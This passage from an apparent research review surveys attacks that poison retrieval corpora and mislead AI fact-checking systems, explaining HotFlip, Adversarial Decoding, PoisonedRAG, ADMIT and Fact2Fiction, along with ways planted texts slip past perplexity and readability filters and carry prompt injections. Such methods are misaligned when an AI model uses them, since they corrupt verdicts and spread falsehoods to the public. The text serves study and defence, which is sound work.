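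A stray word in front of a claim still looks odd, so the researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, write complete claims that contained a trigger and fitted a given piece of evidence. They produced 156 claims with each kind of trigger and checked them by hand. The fact-checker performed 38.4% worse than on the original FEVER claims when the triggers came from the first search, and 23.8% worse when they came from the meaning-preserving one. (Going by the F1 scores in the paper, 0.866 and 0.635, the second figure would be closer to 27%.) The smaller figure is the better estimate of a real weakness. But many of the claims did not have the verdict GPT-2 was supposed to give them, and some were peculiar, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region."

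### Word swaps guided by gradients

Both of these studies found their triggers with versions of HotFlip, a search method from 2018. A fact-checking model may know tens of thousands of words and word parts, and running the model once for each of them at every position would be slow. HotFlip estimates the effect of all the swaps at once. The model represents each word as a vector, and calculus gives the *gradient* of the score at a chosen position, which is the direction in which a small change to that word's vector would raise the score fastest. The estimated effect of a swap is

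estimated change = (new word's vector − old word's vector) · gradient

Suppose the old word is "closed", with the vector (1, 2), and the gradient is (3, −1). Replacing it with "shut", at (1, 1), changes the vector by (0, −1), for an estimated gain of 1. Replacing it with "towel", at (4, 1), changes the vector by (3, −1), for an estimated gain of 10. The estimate is rough, so the search usually tests the most promising words on the model before choosing one. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals.

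Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to retrievers in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Their search started with an ordinary passage and tried to bring its vector as close as possible to those of a group of similar questions. Each step picked a position at random, used the gradient to find 100 possible replacements, measured the actual effect of each and kept the best. The result after 5,000 steps was a 50-token passage. In a collection of about 2.7 million passages, one such passage reached the top 20 results of a retriever called Contriever for 84.2% of test questions. With each of four other retrievers, a single passage succeeded on at most 1.0% of questions, but 500 passages succeeded on at least half.

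Some of this success came from the length of the passages' vectors. Contriever ranked passages by dot product, which tends to give longer vectors higher scores, and the search had found passages with unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues limited the length of every passage's vector, the success rate of 50 planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

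The finished passages were gibberish with a few relevant words. A passage aimed at basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell" among words about bracelets, elk and cinematography. The score didn't reward grammar or sense, so the search chose words by the direction of their vectors. Retrievers learn from real text, so their training does little to separate the vectors of meaningless strings from those of meaningful ones. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a sentence about earning interest on loans has a similar vector to a jumble of "to", "money" and "taxes".

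A passage built this way can still carry a message. Zhong and colleagues began the text with a false sentence about a government conspiracy and let the search change only the words after it. Ten such passages reached Contriever's top 20 results for 59.6% of questions. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether a language model that read the passages would repeat the false sentence.

The gibberish was easy to detect by its perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model). In *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov measured perplexity with GPT-2. In MS MARCO, a collection of about eight million web passages, 99% scored below 220. The lowest score for any text built by gradient-guided swaps was 1,308, so a filter could remove all of these texts while losing almost no genuine passages.

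Slow generation was another obstacle. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) largely removed it in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* by cutting the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. They also found that the attack was weaker against more recent retrievers and performed poorly when the attacker had no access to the target retriever's internals.

### Adversarial Decoding

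*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a search that builds a text from left to right instead of swapping words in a finished one. The attacker doesn't need the retriever's gradients, only the ability to submit texts and see the vectors it returns.

The search starts from a fixed text that the attacker wants the retriever to return and adds 30 tokens to the end. It keeps ten unfinished versions of the text at once, a technique called *beam search*, because a token that scores well now can lead to poor options later. For each version, a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, proposes the ten most likely next tokens, which makes 100 candidates. The search scores them all, keeps the best ten and repeats until it has added all 30 tokens. One document takes less than two minutes on a single graphics processor.

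Each candidate receives two scores. The *similarity score* is the average cosine similarity between the whole document, including the fixed text, and a sample of the questions the attacker is targeting. The *readability score* comes from asking the Llama model whether the text is readable. A plain "yes" or "no" would be of little use, since adding one word seldom changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead use the raw numbers that the model computes for the two answers before it chooses one. If y is the number for "yes" and n the number for "no",

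readability = (y − n) / (y + n)

With y = 21 and n = 19, for example, the score is 2/40 = 0.05. Any score above 0.05 counts as 0.05, so making a text more readable beyond that point doesn't raise its score. The total is a weighted sum of the two scores.

Suppose someone wants a page to appear for questions about why the Orle Bridge closed, and the text so far ends with "Drivers asked about the bridge". The table gives invented scores, weighted equally, for three possible next words.

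| Next word | Readability | Readability after the cap | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closure | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| yesterday | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| bridge | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

On similarity alone, the search would choose "bridge", and the text would begin to repeat itself. The readability score puts "bridge" last. Without the cap, "yesterday" would score 0.71 and "closure" 0.70, so the search would choose "yesterday", making the sentence smoother but less useful for retrieval. A search that kept two versions would keep the ones with "closure" and "yesterday" and drop the one with "bridge".

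Making documents more readable reduces how often they are retrieved. In the 2024 version of the work, which used a similar readability score, documents built without the score reached Contriever's top ten for 73% of questions, compared with 64% for documents built with it. Documents built with gradient-guided swaps reached the top ten for 69%.

### Why low perplexity is not enough

BEAST, a method that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, also uses beam search and builds its texts from likely words, but it doesn't score readability. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to retrieval and compared the two methods using two filters. One used the model Qwen3-8B to measure perplexity and rejected any text with a higher perplexity than 99% of real documents. The other used GPT-4o to rate readability from 0 to 5 and rejected any text rated below 2, a standard that 97% of MS MARCO documents met.

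| Filter | Share of Adversarial Decoding texts caught | Share of BEAST texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Readability | 0% | 81.8% |

The perplexity filter missed most of the BEAST texts even though they are plainly unnatural. Samples in the paper repeat a brand name every few words and contain aimless questions. Repetition is easy to predict, which keeps perplexity low, and perplexity does not measure whether the sentences make sense together. After "the bridge the bridge the bridge", a language model gives more repetition a high probability. If it gives each further word a probability of 1/2, those words have a perplexity of 2. An honest sentence can easily have a higher perplexity. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/256, the last being part of an unfamiliar name such as "Orle", have a perplexity of about 11.

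In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues tested the same point more directly by running their search without the readability score. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three yes-or-no questions each about whether the result was meaningless. The answers were enough to identify every generated text without rejecting any real documents. Using a better model to propose the words made almost no difference, so the later improvement came from the readability score.

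The 0% in the table is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of texts they tested, and percentages such as 13.3% and 81.8% could come from samples as small as 15 and 11. The cap also places the texts close to the filter's limit. In a separate check on 20 prompts, GPT-4o gave texts with a readability score of 0.05 an average of 2.1, just above the cut-off of 2, while three student volunteers gave them 3.9.

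A stricter cut-off would catch more of the texts but also reject more genuine pages. In a version from March 2025, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a readability filter strict enough to catch 80% of their texts would discard 63.3% of real documents, while one that caught the same share of BEAST texts would discard none. The combined filter from 2024, which uses six yes-or-no answers, did better, catching 70% of the texts and discarding 16% of the real documents. That is still far too many for a search engine to discard, but the result suggests that several weak judgements are harder to evade than one.

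The texts are "readable" only in a modest sense. The published samples are mostly grammatical, but they name a product in nearly every clause and make no argument, much like the keyword-stuffed pages that were once common in search results. A person who opened one would probably find it strange. The filter tests show that the texts can pass two automatic checks, which matters most where nobody reads the sources.

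### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

The main demonstration in *Adversarial Decoding* makes a RAG system express love or hatred for a brand. When the planted document was among the five that a model received, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave the negative opinion in 66% to 81% of cases and the positive one in 69% to 89%. Each document began with a prompt injection, a fixed text that openly ordered the model to state the opinion. The search produced only the 30 readable tokens that followed, which served to get the document retrieved.

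The results may not hold for newer systems. The three models are small and date from 2024, and in the experiments on search agents by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never worked on models from 2025 and 2026. The two filters in the paper checked only how the text was written, so a filter that looks for commands might have caught the documents.

Retrieval was the harder step. The documents reached the top five for 46.0% of questions with Contriever, 23.5% with the newer retriever GTE-Qwen2 and 19.5% with GTE, also newer. If Llama gave the negative opinion at the same 81% rate whichever retriever supplied the document, the whole attack would succeed on about 37% of questions with Contriever (0.460 × 0.81) and 16% with GTE. Passages that GPT-4o wrote when asked to mention the brand many times reached Contriever's top five for only 6% of questions, so the search improved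 retrieval over ordinary writing.

A second experiment is closer to fact-checking. Zhang and colleagues took 20 documents from a collection of fake news and used the search to add an ending to each. The share of relevant questions for which the document reached the top five results rose from 4.5% to 33.5% with Contriever, from 16.5% to 43.0% with GTE-Qwen2 and from 17.0% to 34.0% with GTE. They did not give the documents to a language model to read, so the experiment shows that automated search can make an existing falsehood easier to find, but not whether the falsehood would change a verdict.

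All of these figures come from testing documents on the retriever they were built for. In the 2024 tests, documents built for Contriever reached its top ten for 64.5% of questions, but reached the top ten of two other retrievers, Sentence-T5 and MiniLM, for only 1.9% and 2.4%. Zhong and colleagues had earlier found that gibberish passages also transferred poorly. The passages succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions when moved to a similar retriever and on none when moved to one from a different family. They also failed completely against BM25, a traditional method that ranks pages by matching words. The March 2025 version of *Adversarial Decoding* lists poor transfer as a limitation and a possible basis for a defence. The published version omits this and reports no new transfer test.

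The trigger words of 2019 carried over quite well from one model to another. A likely reason is that models trained on the same examples had learned the same shortcut, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction. The exact position of a text among a retriever's vectors depends more on chance in that retriever's training, so the method mainly threatens systems built on a known retriever that anyone can download or query. A commercial search engine is a much harder target because it keeps its ranking private and combines many signals.

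Later work still scores fluency but produces the text differently. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write short planted passages directly and rewards it for low perplexity, which the researchers found necessary to avoid grammatical errors and inconsistencies. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) also builds fluency into its search, and reports that simple filters alone cannot stop its passages. Combining checks on the retriever with limits on any one document's influence on the answer worked better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) changes the retrievers themselves by training them on manipulated texts, including gradient-guided swaps.

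## False evidence written to mislead fact-checking systems

The texts built by searching over words were often retrieved, but they made no argument. A language model can write a short passage that argues for a conclusion and cites reports and officials that don't exist. Several research groups have added such passages to a fact-checking system's sources and counted how often its verdict changed.

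The idea of planting false evidence is older than today's chatbots. Liu and colleagues describe AdvAdd, a 2022 attack that used a fake-news generator to add articles to the sources used by fact-checking systems. The systems became less accurate as more articles were added, and they were especially easy to mislead when the correct verdict was "not enough information". In later attacks, the attacker prepares more carefully by finding out what the honest evidence contains or how the system reaches its verdicts.

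### PoisonedRAG

Papers on most of these later attacks compare them with PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues designed for question answering. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and GPT-4 writes a text of about 30 words that implies this answer. The software then gives a model only the question and this text. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another text, up to a limit of 50. It usually needed only one to three attempts. Finally, the software puts the question in front of the text so that the retriever will rank the text highly.

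Planted passages that put the question before the false text worked better than either part alone. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, five such passages per question made PaLM 2 give the false answer 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 69% with only the false text and 3% with only the question.

In that experiment, however, the system retrieved five passages for PaLM 2 to read for each question, and on average 96% of them came from the attacker. Wu and colleagues argue that a real fact-checker draws on reliable sources, so it will normally still retrieve some honest evidence. They designed their attack, ADMIT, for this situation.

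### Practising against the honest evidence

In ADMIT, the attacker builds a small imitation of the target system to practise on. Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool, searches the web with questions based on the claim and labels whether each result supports or contradicts it. ADMIT keeps up to five results that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. If there are too few, it adds relevant but inconclusive results or has a model write some evidence. These snippets stand in for the honest evidence that the real system would probably find.

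GPT-4o then serves as both the proxy verifier and the writer. The proxy verifier judges the claim from three of the snippets and explains its verdict. The writer reads the snippets and this explanation, identifies why the proxy verifier did not reach the target verdict, chooses a new approach and writes a passage of up to 50 words. The proxy verifier judges the claim again with the new passage added to the snippets. If it still doesn't return the target verdict, the writer tries again using a record of its failed attempts. The software clears this record after every three failures, because a writer that sees many failed drafts tends to make only small changes to them. After 50 attempts, the software keeps the last passage even if it failed.

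The first draft succeeded for 26% to 46% of passages, depending on the subject, while 19% to 44% used all 50 attempts. Writing five passages for one claim cost $0.40 to $0.70.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label the claim about cracks in the Orle Bridge "supported". A passage that only states that inspectors found cracks would conflict with the council's notice about repainting, so the model may rely on the notice instead or answer "not enough information". A more effective passage would reconcile the notice with the claim, perhaps by describing the repainting as one part of a larger repair. The model could then treat the notice as accurate and still return the false verdict.

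Wu and colleagues use the example of the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The proxy verifier rejected flat denials and invented legal reforms. It accepted a passage that said Amsterdam was the capital under the constitution but The Hague, where the government sits, was the capital in practice. The passage succeeded partly because it changed the meaning of "capital", which a careful fact-checker should have noticed.

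To test how much the preparation mattered, the researchers removed the snippets and the proxy verifier but allowed the same number of attempts. On general-knowledge claims, success against the reasoning model o1-mini fell by about 32 percentage points, although the retriever returned nearly as many planted passages as before. In most of the cases that now failed, o1-mini answered "not enough information", as expected if the passages no longer addressed the objections. But the test removed both parts at once, so the trial and error may account for some of the difference. In a separate test against GPT-4o, allowing only one attempt per passage lowered the success rate by 8 to 17 points.

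The counter-evidence could also be written by a model. For general-knowledge claims, practising against model-written snippets gave a success rate of 74% against GPT-4o, compared with 63% for snippets from the web. For health claims, web snippets gave the higher rate, 59% compared with 42%. This is probably because a model can reproduce the usual objections to a general claim but not those to a specialised one.

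Each finished passage begins with Loki's search questions. When the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, adding these questions raised the average share of planted passages retrieved from 77% to 92% across four retrievers. The four included BM25, which never returned the gibberish passages in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. Plain questions about a claim work with almost any retriever.

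### From one planted passage to five

ADMIT's four benchmarks cover general knowledge (FEVER), science (SciFact), climate change (Climate-FEVER) and health (HealthVer). The researchers took 100 claims from each, half true and half false, and tried to get the opposite of the correct verdict on every one. They used GPT-4o to write one set of passages, which they tested on 11 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ, Mistral Small 24B, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when the system retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten.

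The table shows how success grew with the number of planted passages, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Planted passages | All 11 models, five retrieved | Llama 3.3 70B, ten retrieved | GPT-4o, ten retrieved | o1-mini, ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 53% | 38% | 48% |
| 2 | 63% | 67% | 54% | 55% |
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 61% | 62% |
| 4 | 71% | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 86% | 78% | 68% | 63% |

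When the system retrieves five passages, the fifth planted passage can push out the last honest one, which explains the jump from 71% to 86%. When it retrieves ten, at least half are honest, and the second planted passage adds more than any later one. The 75% is therefore the better measure of how well planted passages work against honest ones. But an honest passage can be on the right subject without settling the claim, so only one or two of five honest passages may contradict the planted ones.

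When the system retrieved ten passages, adding one more planted passage lowered the attack's success rate in 22 of 176 comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute this to verdicts that changed to "not enough information", which they count as failures.

For FEVER, five passages make up less than a millionth of the 5.4 million in the collection. The attack is less surprising than this proportion suggests, because the model reads only the five or ten passages that best match the claim.

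The researchers also adapted earlier attacks to the same claims. With five planted passages and ten retrieved, ADMIT succeeded on average 69% of the time against GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 55% for PoisonedRAG. The retriever returned nearly all the passages from both, so the difference came from the passages' content. Hidden instructions succeeded about 16% of the time, and adding more of them often made them less effective. Against Llama 3.3 70B, their average success rate fell from 40% with one planted text to 25% with five.

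ADMIT had much less of an advantage with a single planted passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, a method for attackers who can add only one text per question. One CorruptRAG text did about as well as one ADMIT passage on the science and climate claims and better on the health claims.

The experiment also shows that a text refined against one model can mislead another, which the studies of persuasion left open. Only GPT-4o was involved in writing the passages, but most of the other ten models were at least as easy to mislead as GPT-4o when the system retrieved five passages. An attacker could also use Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download. In a separate run on FEVER, passages written and tested with it succeeded against GPT-4o 62% of the time, compared with 61% for passages made with GPT-4o.

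The attack succeeded much more often on claims that the system could not already judge. In another set of FEVER claims, it succeeded on 52% of those that GPT-4o had judged correctly both with and without sources, and on 98% of those for which GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. A rumour that no reliable page has addressed would belong in the second group.

Models can also respond differently to the same passage. One planted passage cited a supposedly leaked ministry report to support the claim that sea level at Tuvalu is not rising. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but followed the genuine evidence.

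The written justification stated the false verdict in every successful attack but did not always support it. In one case, o1-mini returned "refuted" and then gave an explanation that agreed with the honest evidence. A reader could have spotted the contradiction, but software that recorded only the verdict would have missed it.

### Splitting a claim into questions

Some fact-checking systems split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one separately. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, InFact and DEFAME. InFact, which won a fact-checking competition in 2024, writes a list of sub-questions, answers them from separate searches and combines the answers. DEFAME chooses its searches as it goes. It has six steps (plan, execute, summarize, develop, judge and justify) and can repeat the process up to three times before reaching a verdict (*Taxonomy of Risks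 on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, 2026).

For the claim about the Orle Bridge, the sub-questions might be who inspected the bridge, what reason the council gave for closing it and where the story about cracks first appeared. A planted passage about cracks causing the closure would not answer the third question, and the retriever probably would not return it for that search. A genuine page might show that the story began as a joke in a satirical newsletter. That one answer could be enough to refute the claim, even if the planted passage had corrupted the other two answers.

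Fact2Fiction, an attack developed by He and colleagues, tries to predict the questions that a fact-checking system will generate about a claim. A language model splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions and guesses up to five search queries for each. It also plans a false answer to every sub-question before any text is written, so that the answers are consistent with each other. A second model then writes texts of about 30 words that support the planned answers, and the software puts one of the guessed queries in front of each text.

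The researchers tested the attack on the professionally checked claims in AVeriTeC, each of which comes with its own search results, 823 on average. They added planted texts equal to between 1% and 8% of that number, or roughly 8 to 66 per claim. The attacker and the fact-checking systems both used GPT-4o mini. The table shows the share of verdicts that the attack reversed, including those of a simple system that searches once for the whole claim.

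| System | Attack | 1% planted | 2% planted | 4% planted | 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 49.4% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 40.9% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.6% | 59.9% |

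Splitting the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG but much less against Fact2Fiction. At the highest dose, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 57.4% on the simple system, 42.4% on DEFAME and 45.3% on InFact. When every wrong verdict is counted, not only full reversals, Fact2Fiction misled DEFAME on 74.7% of claims and InFact on 77.0% at the same dose.

The guessed search queries mattered when the attacker could plant many texts. When each text began with the whole claim instead, as in PoisonedRAG, the success rate at the 8% dose fell from 63.6% to 49.4% on DEFAME and from 59.9% to 47.8% on InFact. The content of the texts also mattered. At the 1% dose on DEFAME, both attacks supplied about 65% of the retrieved items, but Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of verdicts and PoisonedRAG reversed 33.5%.

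ADMIT's results raise doubts about how much protection separate searches give. Wu and colleagues also tried their passages on an agent based on GPT-4o that wrote its own search queries and could keep searching before it decided. With five planted passages per claim and five retrieved per search, the attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, it succeeded more often than it did against GPT-4o with a single search. ADMIT's passages begin with several questions about the claim, so they may have matched the agent's queries without any attempt to predict them. The benchmarks and the amount of planted text differ too much to compare the two attacks directly.

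### The cost of publishing justifications

Fact2Fiction's attacker submits the claim to the real system and reads its verdict and justification before writing any false evidence. This is more access than ADMIT assumes, but every user of a public fact-checking service has it.

The attack uses the justification in two ways. First, it aims the false answers at the system's stated reasons. If the system refuted the bridge claim because the council's notice mentions only repainting, the planted texts would deal with the notice instead of describing cracks in general. Second, it directs more texts at the sub-questions that the justification relies on most. The planner gives each sub-question a weight w, and if the attacker can plant m texts in total, the number for sub-question k is

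mₖ = m × wₖ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₗ), rounded up

where l is the number of sub-questions. With eight texts and weights of 5 for the council's reason, 2 for the inspection and 1 for the origin of the story, the planner assigns five, two and one.

The attack benefited more from using the justification to decide where to put the texts than from using it to plan the false answers. On InFact at the 1% dose, dividing the texts equally among the sub-questions lowered the success rate from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG's rate. This 12.4-point drop is the largest effect the study found for justifications. Planning the false answers without the justification lowered the rate only to 43.4%. An attacker who can plant more texts has less need to choose between questions, and at the 2% dose equal division lowered the rate by only 1.9 points. He and colleagues did not test the attack with both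 uses removed, so the full value of the justification to an attacker is unknown.

They describe the result as a trade-off between transparency and security. A justification lets people check the reasoning, but attackers can also use it to find which piece of evidence to undermine. Liu and colleagues already list attacks guided by justifications as a separate category, and the full fact-checking articles now requested in the CLEF competition would give attackers even more information.

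Withholding justifications looks like a poor solution to this problem. At the 8% dose, Fact2Fiction still reversed 56.9% of InFact's verdicts even when it did not use the justification to distribute its texts, and ADMIT works without any justification from its target. An attacker could also run a private copy of DEFAME, which is open source, and read the justifications there. Withholding justifications would also take away ordinary users' best chance of noticing a bad verdict, such as the one that o1-mini's explanation contradicted.

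### Evidence revised until it looks credible

While ADMIT revises a passage until it changes a verdict, MISBELIEF, the framework in *The Facade of Truth*, revises comments that support a false claim to make them look authentic, then measures how much they raise a model's belief in the claim. GPT-4.1 plays three roles. The *planner* writes three comments, styled as social media posts, that hint at the claim without directly endorsing it. The *reviewer* judges how authentic each comment seems. The *refiner* rewrites the comment to fix the problems the reviewer found while keeping the hint. The review and rewriting can repeat for up to five rounds, but the main results use three.

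GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, three for each of 200 articles on each of eight topics. For each article, the easy claim had an obvious error, the medium one mixed true and false details, and the hard one stayed close to the article but distorted it.

The revisions made the comments longer and more specific. After three rounds, their average length had grown from 23 to 51 words. The share that mentioned a date or time had risen from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share that named one of five large news organisations had risen from 0.8% to 26.5%.

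The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen-Turbo to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). They tested Qwen-Turbo both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are GPT-5's average scores:

| What GPT-5 read | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Claim with the planner's first drafts | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
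| Claim with comments after one round | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Claim with comments after three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

On the hard claims, GPT-5's scores shifted from disbelief to belief, mostly in the first round of revision. A single comment from the third round raised its scores by 85.4%.

Across all the models and levels of difficulty, belief rose by an average of 93.0%, but percentages are slightly misleading on a scale that starts at 1. The published scores give an average rise of about 117% on the easy claims and 78% on the hard ones, because the easy claims started closer to 1. Yet the models ended up believing the hard claims more. Rises in points are easier to interpret, such as GPT-5's rise of 1.97 points on the hard claims, which is about half the length of the scale.

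A higher score is not always a mistake, because the researchers told the models to judge each claim from the evidence provided, and all of it supported the claim. They did not test true claims with similar comments, so the scores cannot show whether the models were more easily swayed on false claims than on true ones. The way the comments were written clearly made a difference, though. The planner's first drafts also supported the hard claims, but GPT-5 scored those claims slightly lower with the drafts than with no evidence.

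Qwen-Turbo's belief scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning than without. *The Facade of Truth* suggests that a reasoning model may build on the premises it receives when it should question them. The comparison is within one model, and ADMIT's results don't show a consistent pattern. With ten passages retrieved, o1-mini was easier to mislead than GPT-4o when the attacker planted one passage and slightly harder when the attacker planted five.

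Across 800 cases where a user asked what to do, the comments also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Some recommendations changed from waiting for confirmation to acting at once.

Two experts rated a sample of the comments without searching the web and gave them an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5. The study counts 89.5% of the ratings as credible, including scores of 3, which the instructions defined as somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing. The experts weren't asked whether they believed the claims after reading the comments, so the ratings are evidence that the comments looked ordinary but not that they would persuade people. The study also proposes a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which another model warns about what the evidence seems intended to achieve.

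### Simulated sources and older models

None of these experiments placed false evidence on the live web. ADMIT added its passages to offline copies of each benchmark's collection, and Fact2Fiction added its texts to saved search results. Their success rates therefore reflect whether a retriever selects the false text, but not whether a search engine would first find a new page and rank it above established ones. MISBELIEF does not include retrieval.

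The newest of these attacks has the highest success rate. *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets two copies of a model to argue for opposite verdicts, with each side choosing at every stage whether to appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. The argument for the false verdict becomes the misleading passage. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against Qwen3-32B, but the model read only the claim and this passage. In an estimated 23.5% of trials, it would have given the attacker's verdict without the passage. When those trials were excluded, the success rate was 99.0%.

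Almost any competent argument seems to work when there is no opposing evidence. When Huang and colleagues chose appeals at random instead of using the learned choice, success fell only from 97.9% to 95.6%. These figures are not comparable with ADMIT's 75%, because at least half of the passages retrieved in that test were honest.

The planted texts are also much shorter than ordinary web pages. Fact2Fiction limits them to about 30 words and ADMIT to 50, not counting the search questions placed before them. At that length, every sentence can support the attack. A convincing web page would need other material around the false text, which might make the page match the claim less closely or give the model reasons to doubt the false text. This difference would be smaller in a system that divides pages into small chunks, since it could retrieve the false paragraph without the rest of the page.

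Most of the texts came without a web address, publisher or date, so when a planted passage named a ministry, the model had no such details to compare with that name. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real fact-checkers use such details. Models responded to source labels in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, so planted text on an unknown website might mislead them less often than these experiments suggest. A planted edit on Wikipedia might mislead them more often, because it would benefit from the site's reputation. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) could help to separate these effects. It keeps the false claim the same but presents it as a bare assertion in a personal post, as part of a guide or review, or on an official-looking page with ratings, certificates and reports that seem to confirm it.

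The choice of claims can lower or raise an attack's measured success rate. Fact2Fiction used only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack, much as ADMIT did with GPT-4o. This stops researchers from counting old mistakes as successes, but it also leaves out many of the claims on which a system is least certain and probably easiest to mislead. However, a model can answer the same question differently each time, so it would get some of the selected claims wrong on a second run even without an attack. Fact2Fiction reports no second run on clean evidence. Its crudest attack, which only repeated false claims or called true ones false, reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's at the 1% dose. If this attack had any effect, chance alone would reverse a smaller share of verdicts.

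Most of the models tested are old. All 11 in the ADMIT tests date from early 2025 or before, Fact2Fiction's main results come from GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5, the newest model in any of these experiments, came out in August 2025. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, and their attack, which planted web pages that agreed on a false claim, succeeded far less often than ADMIT. But their search agents were recommending products and services, and the planted pages did not rebut specific counter-evidence.

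## Rewording the claim to change the verdict

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECEIVE-AFC* that an attacker who changes only the claim just has to submit text to the fact-checking system. Unlike an attacker who plants false evidence, this attacker does not have to tamper with the system's sources or get a new page into the search results.

Rewording a claim also affects fewer people than planting a passage, because it changes only the check of that wording, while a planted passage can affect anyone who asks about its subject. Rewording would suit someone whose own posts are going to be checked, such as a person spreading a rumour on a site that labels false posts. The new wording still has to convey the rumour to people who read the posts.

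### One claim in three wordings

Rewording can interfere with both the search for evidence and the model's judgement of it.

An example is the false claim that Tarnwick council closed the Orle Bridge to lorries because inspectors found cracks in it. In this example, the council also runs the cattle market, and the bridge is the town's oldest. The searches below are invented, but the rewordings use methods from published studies.

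| Wording | Likely search | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Orle Bridge closed lorries cracks | The council's notice about repainting and the inspectors' report |
| "The body that runs Tarnwick's cattle market barred lorries from the town's oldest bridge because inspectors found cracks in it." | Tarnwick cattle market lorries oldest bridge | Market history and lorry parking rules |
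| "Tarnwick council, which resurfaced the High Street in May and reopened the swimming pool in June, closed the Orle Bridge to lorries because inspectors found cracks in it." | Tarnwick council High Street swimming pool bridge | Council newsletters, with the notice lower down or missing |
| "A check on one of Tarnwick's bridges turned up damage." | Tarnwick bridge damage check | A true report of cracks in the railway viaduct |

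With the first rewording, the system must work out which body and which bridge the claim means before it can find the notice. The second adds true details that compete with the important words. The third replaces the false claim with a true one, because the viaduct really is damaged. It may get the verdict "supported", and that verdict would be correct.

### When a rewording counts as an attack

A changed verdict is the system's fault only if the reworded claim keeps both its meaning and its correct label. For example, "Inspectors found a hole in the Orle Bridge" is just as false as the original, but it is a different claim.

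A 2019 competition to mislead fact-checking systems penalised wrong labels. Under the rules in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), a team's score was the systems' average error rate on its claims, multiplied by the share of its claims that the organisers accepted as grammatical and correctly labelled. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, describe the winning entry. Their program, based on GPT-2, combined material from two linked Wikipedia articles into one-sentence claims that no single piece of evidence could settle. They also wrote about a third of their 155 claims by hand. The systems failed on 78.8% of the claims and the organisers accepted 84.8%, for a score of 66.8%. Because the claims were new, the organisers had no original meaning to compare them with.

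In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote existing claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset, as casual conversation. According to Liu and colleagues, the rewording cut one retriever's recall (the share of relevant documents it found) from 90% to 72.2%.

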